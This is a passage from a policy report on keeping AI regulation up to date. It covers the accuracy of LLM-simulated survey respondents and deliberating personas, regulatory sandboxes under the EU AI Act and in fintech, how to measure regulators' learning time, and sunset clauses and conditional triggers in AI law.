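5. Deliberation: several personas read one another's arguments, reply over a few rounds and then answer the question again.

The method became popular through *Out of One, Many* (2023), in which Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the social and demographic backgrounds of Americans and had it answer for them. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at only about 0.02 among political independents in the 2020 data, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026). GPT-3 may have relied heavily on party affiliation, which is a poor predictor of how an independent will vote.

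Researchers have since built "digital twins", which replace the short profile with detailed information about one real person, such as a long interview. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an early project with more than 1,000 twins that reached a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on a major American survey. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the twins in a later study did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on.

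In all these methods, researchers treat each simulated respondent as a random draw from the real people who fit the profile, an assumption that *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) spells out. Thousands of people may fit the same profile and disagree with one another, so simulated respondents with the same profile should disagree about as much.

### Six tests of a simulation

| Test | What to check |
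|---|---|
| Average | Is the overall level of support right? |
| Spread | Do simulated people disagree as much as real people? |
| Subgroup differences | Are the right groups more in favour, and by the right amount? |
| Change over time | Do the answers move when real opinion moves? |
| New proposals | Are the answers accurate on questions that pollsters have never asked? |
| Discussion | Do simulated people change their minds as real people do after hearing one another? |

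A simulation can pass the first test and fail the next two. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people support requiring AI developers to hold a licence, and two simulations both produce that figure.

| | Share of population | Real support | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City residents | 60% | 70% | 100% | 40% |
| Rural residents | 40% | 45% | 0% | 90% |
| Everyone | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

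Simulation A gives every person the most common answer in their group. This removes disagreement within each group and widens the gap between the groups from 25 points to 100. Simulation B swaps the groups' results. An official who looked only at the bottom row would think both simulations were perfectly accurate, and might spend the campaign budget persuading the wrong people.

### Averages, spread and subgroups

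*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compares two ways of predicting poll results with a language model. It takes 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults and divides the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. One method has GPT-4o-mini answer each question 20 times as a member of each group. The other asks it what percentage of each group would choose each option.

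Asking for percentages worked better than simulating individuals. It came closer to the real average in 73 per cent of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, and closer to the full distribution of answers in 77 per cent. The two methods differed most in the spread of answers. The simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times, much like Simulation A, so simulating individuals badly understated disagreement. Asking for percentages overstated disagreement, but by only a tenth as much. It still missed the average answer by about 15 per cent of the response scale.

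Gong and colleagues could also partly predict where the better method would fail. A statistical model given only the question and the group explained about half of the variation in overall error on new questions, but only about a quarter of the variation in error on the average answer. No similar approach worked for the simulated individuals. They suggest using AI where the expected error is small and polling people where it is large. Their results come from one small model released in 2024, whose training data may have included summaries of the survey. The better method also estimates a group's poll results without simulating individual people, so an official cannot ask a persona why it objects.

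Newer models have the same trouble with personas. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, by putting eight policy questions from South Korean national surveys to 640 personas. With GPT-6 Sol, the personas' support for a policy differed from real support by an average of 29 points across demographic groups. On housing, 98 per cent of personas preferred looser income limits for home loans, compared with 53 per cent of real respondents. Where two real groups differed, the personas got the direction of the difference right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51, which is no better than chance.

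The personas were also too alike. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people with the same characteristics. More detailed personas did not help much. GPT-6 Sol missed the national figures by an average of 41 points without a persona, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with a life story as well. Jang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the models might do better with it on.

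American results are similar. Smith (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) adds in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that the twins exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, as Simulation A does. A language model may not be necessary, since *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which a statistical method without one matched the best simulated respondents.

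### Changing opinions and new questions

Opinion about AI could shift within days of a serious incident, so a simulation used for AI policy would have to keep up. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared five polls with language models' predictions of the share of voters who would view each candidate favourably in the 2024 American presidential campaign. The predictions came from nine model set-ups, queried almost every day during the campaign. All nine overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40 per cent. The median prediction was about 60 per cent, 10 to 15 points above the average of the polls, and two models predicted more than 80 per cent. For Donald Trump the errors were mostly 5 to 10 per cent, and their direction depended on the poll.

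Many set-ups repeated the same figure for days at a time, and GPT-4o's figure for Trump never changed. Giving models access to the internet did not reliably improve their accuracy. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on a decade of varied coverage of Trump, but much less about Harris as a presidential candidate. A new AI bill is more like Harris, since the training data will contain little about it. However, the models are now two years old, and the researchers asked them plain questions without trying to get the best possible predictions.

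*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a study by Morris, Leff and Enns at the survey company Verasight, found that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a random sample of real people, the same increase would cut the margin of error from about 4.4 points to 1.4. The larger simulation helped so little because simulated respondents all share the model's mistakes, which don't cancel out the way real people's individual quirks tend to.

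Verasight has an interest in these results because it sells surveys of real people, but some of its evidence is fairly favorable to simulation. Its *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports that in 14 Senate races, synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day. An error of that size might be tolerable in a rough first estimate. But elections are among the most heavily polled and discussed events, unlike the rules an AI regulator proposes.

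Simulations have done better at predicting which of two messages will have more effect. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. This is useful to an official who is choosing between two explanations of a policy and does not need to know the exact level of support.

The answers also depend on what the official includes in the prompt. In *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance* (2026), Zhang, Shan and colleagues had models infer Reddit users' attitudes to three families of AI models from 1,821 conversations. They scored opposition as −1, neutrality as 0 and support as 1. Adding favourable arguments to the last message from another user raised the simulated attitude by an average of 0.45, while only rewording the message had little effect. They did not test whether the real users'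 attitudes would have changed as much. Still, a ministry that includes the best arguments for its proposal in the prompt could easily produce a simulated public that favours it without meaning to.

### Change through discussion

Jang and colleagues also had their personas debate for three rounds in groups of six, with three on each side. Each persona could read everything the others had said. With GPT-6 Sol, the results looked like good deliberation. The personas answered one another's points and nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and 35 to 50 per cent changed sides.

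To check whether the discussion had caused these changes, Jang and colleagues ran the same personas alone, with each seeing only its own earlier statements. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same balance of opinion as they had after discussion. Reading the transcripts would not have revealed this. When two other models rated the quality of the debates, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well on most measures as groups in which many did.

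Jang and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing personas with a real citizens' panel that considered in 2017 whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each model, they built 498 personas from the records of people who had answered the first survey. The figures below show support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Six simulated panels |
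|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57.0% | 29 to 89% |
| After studying the arguments | 59.3% | 34 to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31 to 49% |

All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping construction, although the real panel recommended resuming it. The models could state the real outcome correctly when asked directly, so lack of knowledge does not explain the error. The personas also responded oddly to arguments, and were less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when it had no named source. When the researchers presented the argument as the persona's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 per cent switched.

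The comparison is not exact, because the real session lasted three days and included experts and moderators. That might explain errors in how the personas changed their minds, but not errors in their starting opinions, which were already wrong in five of the six models. Jang and colleagues write that their results are evidence against letting simulated participants stand in for the public in policy decisions.

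### The case for simulated pilots

A simulated public can help officials prepare to consult real people, even if it isn't representative. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, says a four-week survey costs $20,000. Researchers could first test and revise their questions on simulated respondents, then spend that money on a better survey. Real polls have problems too. Parikh and colleagues note that response rates for American telephone surveys fell from more than 35 per cent in the 1990s to 6 per cent in 2018. Many small towns and individual legislators can't afford polls at all, so without a simulation they may have to guess.

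Most simulations use multiple-choice questions, which limits what officials can learn from them. *Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked at 53 simulation studies and found that only 11 included any free text. It argues that models should answer in their own words, because free answers can raise points the researchers did not expect and show that a question is ambiguous.

A simulated stakeholder's objection can be useful even if few or no real stakeholders would raise it. If a persona in the role of a small AI developer points out that a draft rule contains two conflicting reporting deadlines, an official can confirm this by reading the draft. A mistaken objection wastes a few minutes. Finding such objections is therefore a good task to delegate to AI, by Ascher's test of whether an answer is easy to check.

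A long list of simulated objections can look complete when it isn't. Language models are likely to produce objections that people have often written down, and may miss one that depends on how a particular hospital or factory works. Jang and colleagues could not measure how well the personas' arguments covered those of real people, because their surveys recorded people's opinions but not their arguments. A government could measure this coverage by running a simulation before a consultation and comparing the simulated objections with those in the real responses.

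### Government uses

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, has built a tool called Echo for this kind of preparation. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and several personas respond to it. The developers based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups so that the reactions would reflect opinions Singaporeans had expressed. Echo also examines pictures. GovTech's *Before It Goes Public* gives the example of a poster from Britain's 2021 lockdown, which showed women doing housework and looking after children while the only man relaxed on a sofa. The British government withdrew it within days.

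In one trial, the agency tested a sample announcement of a $2 billion addition to a scheme that helps employers raise low wages. A persona of a small business owner complained about costs and regulation. Another, described as a critical intellectual, asked what would change once the three years of support ended. The agency observes that clearer wording could answer the first complaint, but that the second was about the policy itself.

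Focus groups can take months to organise and analyse, so an early test of this kind could save time if it prevents a second round. GovTech Singapore has not published figures on the time saved. It describes the personas' reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and wants to improve focus groups, not reduce their number. Since the personas draw on past focus groups, they are probably least reliable on subjects those groups never discussed, which may include new kinds of AI.

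Parlex, a tool built by the British government's Incubator for AI, searches years of parliamentary speeches, questions and committee papers. The government describes it in *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* as offering insight into how parliament "might react to a new policy if it were debated tomorrow". But Murray (2025), a minister at the department responsible, said in a written answer in October that Parlex was a search and analysis tool for existing public records and did not involve a new forecasting system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology likewise stresses in its official record how hard it is to find relevant debates by keyword.

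Predicting how legislators will react to a bill is easier to defend than predicting how the public will. Legislators leave long public records, and civil servants have always tried to guess their reactions. If the guess is wrong, legislators can still speak and vote against the bill. The public may not get a chance to object if a ministry decides that it already knows what people think from a simulation.

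### Prediction and consent

Political campaigns are interested in simulated voters too. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, Greenwood (2026) accepts that simulated voters may offer useful predictions but argues that they are fundamentally different from human beings. One important difference for governments is that a simulated person cannot authorise a policy or object to it.

Even a perfect simulation of the public could not consent on the public's behalf. Suppose a model could predict how every citizen would vote in a referendum, and a government announced the predicted result without holding the vote. The outcome would be the same, but nobody would have agreed to it. Similarly, a surgeon has to ask a patient who is awake before operating, even if he is certain she would accept. The simulated citizens also could not refuse to take part, organise a campaign, sue the government or vote it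 out of office.

On unfamiliar subjects, people may also have no settled opinion to predict. The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that people answer surveys by averaging whatever considerations come to mind. Most people have no firm view on which AI models should need a licence. They may form one only when they are asked and hear what others think, so asking them helps to create the opinion that the government wants to know.

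Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that ordinary polls do not supply consent either. A thousand respondents cannot authorise a law for millions of others, yet governments routinely use polls. Consultations also do not represent the whole population, and an accurate simulation could draw attention to people who never respond to them.

That reply justifies using simulations as evidence, as governments use polls, but not replacing a consultation with one. A consultation lets people whom officials did not think to ask supply facts that no model has seen. In American rulemaking, those people can also require the agency to answer significant objections. An agency that closed its comment period early because it had simulated the comments would save a month or two, but the people affected would lose that power.

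The comparison with surgery also suggests an exception. Doctors may act on what an unconscious patient would probably want, because they cannot ask. A simulation might also be better than nothing in an emergency that leaves no time to consult people, such as a fast-moving cyberattack by AI agents. The government could then make any emergency rule temporary and consult people before extending it.

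## Regulatory sandboxes and regulators' learning time

Officials can learn little from simulated people about how a new product behaves once real people use it. In a regulatory sandbox, they can watch real people use the product in a supervised test. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first sandbox in 2015, for financial technology (fintech) firms. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) cites an OECD count of about 100 sandboxes worldwide by 2023. They now cover fields as different as self-driving cars and legal services.

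Sandboxes are meant to shorten the wait for evidence that does not exist yet, which drafting tools can't do. A sandbox might produce some of that evidence before a product reaches the whole market.

### How a sandbox runs

The EU's AI Act sets out the procedure in unusual detail. Suppose a company has built a system that ranks job applicants, and the company applies to a national authority to test it in a sandbox. Under Article 58, the authority must judge the application by transparent and fair criteria and answer within three months. Small firms generally pay nothing. The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which states the test's objectives, conditions, methods and timetable.

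During the test, which may involve real applicants, the authority looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and advises the company on how to comply with the law. It can suspend the test if a serious risk can't be reduced enough. Afterwards it writes an exit report on what the company did and what both sides learned. Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the company can use this report to help show that its product complies with the Act, and the bodies that assess products must take the report "positively into account". The company remains liable for any damage to other people, but if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authorities cannot fine it for breaking the Act.

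A sandbox can help the firm, other firms and the regulator, but helping one does not guarantee helping the others. The firm gets advice and a document that may speed up its approval. Other firms benefit only if the regulator publishes guidance based on the test. The regulator benefits if it learns whether its rules suit the technology, but the public benefits from that knowledge only if the regulator acts on it.

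The AI Act does more to protect firms' interests than to share what regulators learn from sandboxes. An authority can publish an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the European Commission needs the firm's agreement to read it. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules calls for "wide dissemination of the outcomes", but a firm whose test went badly has good reason to refuse publication. National authorities must publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents, lessons and possible revisions of the Act. These will probably be the main public record of what regulators learn.

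### What learning time measures

Learning time is the interval from a technology's appearance to a well-founded rule about it or a well-founded decision not to make one. It is the part of adaptation in which an institution notices a change, gathers evidence and decides. A decision not to make a rule counts because a regulator learns as much by finding that existing law is good enough as by finding a gap in it.

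The evaluator has some choice over the starting date. For an AI tool that diagnoses skin cancer, it could be when researchers demonstrate the tool, when a company first sells it, or when hospitals use it widely. Any of these will do, as long as the evaluator uses the same one throughout. Starting the clock when the sandbox opens is a mistake, because that leaves out the years in which the regulator did nothing.

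The end date of a regulator's learning time depends on what counts as a well-founded decision. Without a standard of quality, a regulator could cut its learning time to a week by guessing. One workable standard is that the decision relies on evidence about the technology itself, and that the regulator does not have to reverse it within, say, three years because of facts it could have discovered before deciding. This standard penalises carelessness but not a failure to foresee the next generation of AI.

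Leaving out unfinished cases can also make learning times look too short. Suppose a regulator has reached decisions on four of ten technologies, after an average of two years, and the other six have been waiting for five years each. Averaging only the finished cases gives a learning time of two years, but the average for all ten will be at least 3.8 years. Medical studies have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end, and the statistical methods used there would work here too.

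### Money raised by fintech firms

The evidence from fintech sandboxes is mostly about money. In a 2017 review, the FCA reported that its sandbox had reduced the time, and potentially the cost, of bringing new ideas to market, made it easier for firms to raise finance, and let the FCA build consumer safeguards into new products. But the FCA was assessing its own scheme after little more than a year of operation.

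In a more careful assessment, Giulio Cornelli and fellow economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, compared firms in the UK sandbox with similar firms outside it. After entering, participants raised 15 per cent more capital, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50 per cent. They also examined firms' survival and patenting, and concluded that sandboxes help young fintech firms raise money and innovate.

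The economists could not fully explain the gain. Investors may have learned more about the firms through the supervision and had fewer doubts about regulation, which would be useful to everyone. Or they may have treated admission as an endorsement, which could have diverted some money from equally good firms that the FCA had not chosen.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) also used data from the UK sandbox but reached a different conclusion about the participants. They found no evidence that a company's momentum increased significantly after it took part, and some evidence that the sandbox had picked better companies to begin with. But they found that after one start-up joined, more start-ups entered the same industry and those already there raised more money. In a later version of the work, they allowed the sandbox's effect to vary and found no statistically significant overall gain in the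 capital that participants raised.

These results make the 15 per cent figure hard to interpret. It is too high if the FCA picked better firms and the comparison did not fully correct for that, and too low if the sandbox also helped the comparison firms.

Jayoung James Goo and Joo-Yeun Heo (2020) matched nine countries that had fintech sandboxes with nine that had similar national competitiveness scores but no sandbox. Venture capital for fintech rose in the countries with sandboxes. This is weak evidence that the sandboxes caused the rise, because the study covered only 18 countries and a government that opens a sandbox is probably trying to attract fintech firms in other ways too.

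Allen, a law professor at American University, concludes from ten years of such research that sandboxes benefit the firms that take part. But she argues that the research doesn't show how sandboxes have affected regulation more broadly, or whether anyone besides the firms gains from the innovation. Cornelli and colleagues are also cautious about the public benefit, noting that sandboxes often cost public money and that regulators have other aims, including consumer welfare and financial stability. None of the funding studies measured learning time, so governments should not cite them as proof that sandboxes help regulators keep up.

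### What regulators say they learned

A few researchers have studied regulators' learning directly, but they did not measure how long it took. Ahmad Alaassar and colleagues (2020) interviewed regulators who had worked on sandboxes in five jurisdictions. The regulators thought that working with firms had improved their understanding of the technology's risks and of the limits of existing rules. Carl Macrae and Chris Ansell (2024) studied a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis and found that it let the regulator explore what it did not know, though they noted that officials can be uncomfortable as learners. Both studies suggest that sandboxes teach regulators something, although people who have spent a year on a scheme are likely to say that it taught them something. Neither study shows whether the regulators would have learned less, or more slowly, without a sandbox.

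Canada's experience was more discouraging. Allen describes research by Doug Sarro on sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Provincial regulators gave the platforms special terms for the test, then kept supervising them on those terms long after they had nominally left the sandbox. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from traditional finance, or after it had harmed consumers badly enough to attract public attention. They mostly missed the unfamiliar risks that a sandbox is supposed to reveal early.

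A 2019 report for the United Nations Secretary-General's adviser on inclusive finance found that regulators could settle most of the questions that came up in sandboxes without a live test. It also found that an innovation office, which advises firms but doesn't relax any rules, might achieve similar results for less money. Almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the staff and other resources a sandbox would need. If regulators learn mainly by talking to firms, they could start immediately, without first setting up a sandbox.

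### The AI Act's sandboxes and their delay

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026. A count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern in August 2025, cited by Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, found that only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting theirs up, and 16 had not announced any plans. In May 2026, when the EU's legislators provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline, the number in operation was still one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*

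The postponement became law in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Member states now have until 2 August 2027. The regulation also allows the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI, to run a sandbox for the whole EU, but doesn't require it to. That sandbox would cover AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. Small firms would have priority.

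The timetable for the Act as a whole has slipped too. *AI Act* (2025), by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), reports that the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026. The table shows how the sandboxes fit into the current timetable.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 |
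| Original deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2026 |
| Current deadline for national sandboxes | 2 August 2027 |
| Rules apply to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| First annual report due from a sandbox opened on the deadline | August 2028 |
| Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will therefore report its first lessons eight months after the rules for hiring systems take effect, and more than seven years after the Commission proposed the Act. Any revision would then have to go through the EU's legislative process. At the rate of late 2026, METR's time horizon would double more than three times during the one-year postponement alone. An institution intended to speed up learning can take years to set up, and any estimate of the time it saves should account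 for those years.

On 4 December 2026 the EU member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The text covers stopping harmful experiments, collecting and analysing results, and joint guidance on evaluating the sandboxes. It is a recommendation, so countries may ignore it. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) described the Commission's September proposal as more than administrative coordination, calling it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Simplifying regulation this way would require legislators to use the results from the sandboxes.

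### From a test to a changed rule

Very few new rules can be traced to a sandbox. Spain's scheme began testing 12 high-risk AI systems in 2025, and in December the country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the AI Act. The guidelines came quickly and help firms that were not in the sandbox, but they explain an existing law and do not change it.

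Colombia's data protection authority ran a sandbox on building privacy into AI systems from the start. The sandbox contributed to the country's first official guidelines on AI and personal data, External Circular 002 of 2024, which calls for stronger anonymisation and detailed records of how developers design their systems. Colombia had no general law on AI, so the sandbox helped fill a gap. It is unclear which of the circular's requirements came from the tests and which the authority would have adopted anyway.

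Norway's data protection authority publishes reports on its sandbox projects, so outsiders can see what it learned. In one project, the national welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would be on sick leave. The authority concluded that the agency could legally use such a model to support its decisions, but was less certain that the agency could legally develop the model from records of past cases. The project thus identified a specific gap in the law, which only the legislature can close.

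Utah offers the clearest path from a sandbox to a binding law. A 2024 statute created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which studies selected topics, starting with mental health, and can agree to relax rules for individual firms. In 2025 the legislature passed HB 452, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their suppliers may do with users' information. The law took effect in May 2025, a year after the statute that created the office and about two and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Both intervals are shorter than the four years an average major federal rule takes. But Utah is one small state with a legislature that acts quickly, and because the office both did research and made agreements with firms, the law might have been just as good and just as early with the research alone.

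### Selection, capture and relaxed rules

Allen doubts what regulators can learn from a sandbox, mainly because the firms in it are unrepresentative. They volunteer, and the regulator then chooses among them. The regulator learns nothing about firms that designed their products to comply and did not need a sandbox, or about firms that insist the law does not apply to them, which may well be the most dangerous.

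The Mercatus Center's *The Sandbox Paradox* suggests limiting favouritism with broad entry criteria, so that as many qualified firms as possible can take part. It also suggests letting industry groups manage entry for their members. Broad criteria would make the sample of firms less skewed, although they cannot make a reluctant firm volunteer. Letting industry groups manage entry would probably make the sample more skewed, because they would influence what the regulator sees. A regulator that wants to learn could instead choose a question first, such as whether hiring systems treat older applicants fairly, and then recruit different kinds of firms to answer it.

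Sandboxes also tend to be small. If a fault affects one system in 20, a sandbox of 12 systems, the size of Spain's, would miss it about 54 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 12), even if the regulator chose the systems at random and examined them perfectly. Pooling results across countries would help, but *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) argues that the technical infrastructure for this kind of learning is often lacking, and proposes technical sandboxes that would produce the necessary data. International cooperation has a poor record so far. When a network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once, 38 applied, nine passed the assessments and two reached live testing, and the network has not run a second round.

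Working closely with a firm can also lead to what Allen calls cognitive capture, in which officials who get most of their information from an industry gradually adopt its view of the world, especially if the technology is too complicated for them to check what they hear. A sandbox also gives the regulator an incentive to favor the firm, because the regulator chose it and looks bad if it fails. The regulator may become a "cheerleader" and be reluctant to share embarrassing findings with other regulators.

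Supporters can answer that a regulator without a sandbox also depends on what companies tell it, and sees even less of their products. They propose bringing in consumer groups, independent researchers and other authorities. The amended AI Act requires national authorities to involve data protection authorities when a test uses personal data, so officials who did not choose the firm give a second opinion. Allen emphasises giving regulators their own technical staff. These remedies would probably help, but experts are expensive, and many regulators have already found that their sandboxes cost more than they expected.

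Allen objects more broadly to relaxing rules that protect the public. Customers in a test bear a risk so that a firm can innovate and a regulator can learn, and supervision may even make the firm bolder. This objection applies less to the AI Act than to many fintech schemes, because the Act removes fines but keeps firms liable for harm. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review complain that this liability will deter developers from joining. But losing a firm that would join only if someone else paid for the damage may not matter much. Legislators can also put an expiry date on any exemption, which would have made it harder for Canada's special terms to outlast the tests.

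Competition between countries could also weaken the tests. Marcelin warns that developers may choose the least strict sandbox. The Act makes this more tempting because taking part in any country's sandbox is supposed to have the same legal effect throughout the EU. Common testing standards would reduce the temptation.

Faster learning by regulators also burdens everyone who must follow the rules, because the rules change more often. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and therefore a less stable system. A company that has spent a year complying with one interpretation will not want to switch to another six months later, even if the new one is better. The best rate of revision is therefore slower than the fastest possible, particularly for hospitals and small firms that cannot easily change their systems.

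Sandboxes have a more basic limitation for the models that pacing is mainly about, because a test of whether an AI system can escape human control can't safely involve the public. Testing a hiring system on 500 applicants exposes 500 people to possible unfairness, and the authority can stop the test at any time. Sandboxes are also slow by the standards of frontier AI. Three months for admission and a year of testing is long enough for METR's time horizon to double more than four times, so the regulator would be learning about a model that its developer had probably replaced. Evaluators with continuous access inside the companies, as Amodei proposes, would learn about such models sooner. Sandboxes are better suited to hiring tools, medical devices and other products that companies build with these models.

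### How to test whether learning time fell

Comparing a regulator's learning time before and after it opened a sandbox would not isolate the sandbox's effect, because learning time might have fallen anyway. Suppose the regulator's average fell from 48 months to 30, while a similar regulator without a sandbox went from 46 months to 38 over the same period, perhaps because both had started using AI to read evidence. Only about ten of the 18 months could then be attributed to the sandbox. Even this estimate assumes that the two regulators would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful if the more capable one opened the sandbox.

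A lottery would be more convincing. Regulators could list the questions about AI they need to answer, pair those of similar difficulty, and randomly assign one question in each pair to a sandbox and the other to an innovation office that talks to firms but runs no live tests. The lottery should assign questions, not firms, because questions are what the regulator is trying to answer. If each of the EU's 27 countries contributed one pair, each group would have 27 questions, enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. A third group of questions, studied in the usual way, would show whether the innovation office itself saved any time.

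The measured time would have to include setting up the sandbox, divided among the questions it eventually handles. Reviewers would judge whether each decision was well-founded without knowing which method had produced it. Because EU countries share one AI Act, most of these decisions would concern national guidance or recommendations to revise the Act. The study would therefore have to count a reasoned recommendation as an end point.

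As an easier step, each regulator could write down its answer to the question, and how confident it is, before the test begins. The exit report would give the new answer, the evidence for any change, and the rule or guidance the regulator intends to alter. Regulators could publish this part without revealing a firm's trade secrets. If the answers rarely changed, the regulator would have learned little from the live tests, even if the firms had raised a lot of money.

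## Sunset clauses and conditional triggers

The lessons regulators learn from a sandbox improve the law only if someone then changes it. Legislators can plan for such changes in four main ways when they first write a statute.

- Sunset clause: the law expires unless the legislature renews it.
- Review clause: officials must report on the law at set intervals, but it stays in force whatever they find.
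- Delegated updating: an agency may change certain details, such as the size of model the law covers, without a new statute.
- Conditional trigger: the legislature passes the law now, but it takes effect only once a stated condition holds.

Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 requiring developers who train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to test whether it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The drafters expect models of that size to become dangerous in about 2030.

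| Version of the law | If AI advances faster than expected | If AI advances more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Expires at the end of 2031 unless renewed | Smaller models become dangerous in 2028 and the law misses them. Nothing forces a vote until 2031. | Legislators must renew the law for a danger that has not appeared, or let it lapse. |
| Annual review, no expiry | Legislators hear of the gap within a year, but need a new statute to close it. | Developers keep paying for tests that find nothing until the legislature repeals the law. |
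| An agency may change the threshold | The agency can lower the threshold without a vote. | The agency can raise the threshold and exempt harmless models. |
| Starts once an automated test costs under $10,000 | The law starts early if testing tools improve as fast as the dangers grow. Otherwise, dangerous models go untested. | Developers pay nothing, and the law may never start. |

Only delegated updating can extend the law to smaller models without another vote, and it does this by giving unelected officials more power. A sunset clause mainly protects against a law that turns out to be unnecessary or badly designed. It is a poor way to keep up with fast progress, since METR's time horizon would double almost 17 times in five years at its recent rate.

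### The case for temporary laws

Permanent and temporary laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, as Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation*. He thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks because the legislature decides again at the renewal date, when it has more information and the fear that surrounded the first vote may have faded. Alexander Hamilton defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding on similar grounds, arguing that Congress would have to debate the need for an army in public every two years and that the opposition could warn voters if the majority went too far.

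A temporary law may also be easier to pass, since its opponents will get another chance to defeat it. In simplified form, Gersen's comparison is that a law renewed once, after k years, takes less political effort than a permanent one if

initial effort + δᵏ × renewal effort < effort of passing a permanent law

Here δ is the weight legislators give to next year's effort relative to this year's. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of effort, a temporary one takes 60 each time it is passed, and δ is 0.9. A temporary law renewed once takes about 95 units in total if the renewal comes after five years, and about 104 if it comes after three. Gersen also counts the effort of defending a law between votes, which is lower for a short-lived law because its opponents can wait for it to expire. He concludes that neither kind always takes less effort. The difficulty for AI is that fast progress calls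 for short terms, which mean frequent renewals.

The evidence that sunset clauses win votes is mixed. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, cite a study of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress, in which 13 per cent of bills with time limits passed, compared with 5 per cent of permanent ones. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment in which 1,639 American adults saw a proposed law on drug overdoses or Medicaid, with or without a sunset clause. The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. Legislators may behave differently from the public, but a party that offers a sunset clause on an AI law should not count on it to win votes.

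Ranchordás (2015) recommends temporary rules when regulators cannot predict how an innovation will develop, provided someone tests and reviews the rules systematically. For technologies that may prove dangerous, she also suggests "sunrise clauses", which state the safety requirements in advance and give developers time to prepare. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), she considers the complaint that temporary laws leave people unsure of their obligations, and replies that some uncertainty now may help the law keep up with social change and make it more dependable in the long run. The complaint still matters where compliance requires investment. Underhill and Ayres mention that expiring tax credits can discourage long-term spending on renewable energy. Similarly, a company may not build a testing laboratory to comply with a law that could expire in two years.

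### Reassessment or routine renewal

Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976, and about half of US states soon followed. According to Baugus and Bose's *Sunset Legislation in the States*, legislative staff or state auditors typically review an agency under these laws every four to twelve years and recommend keeping it, changing it or letting it expire.

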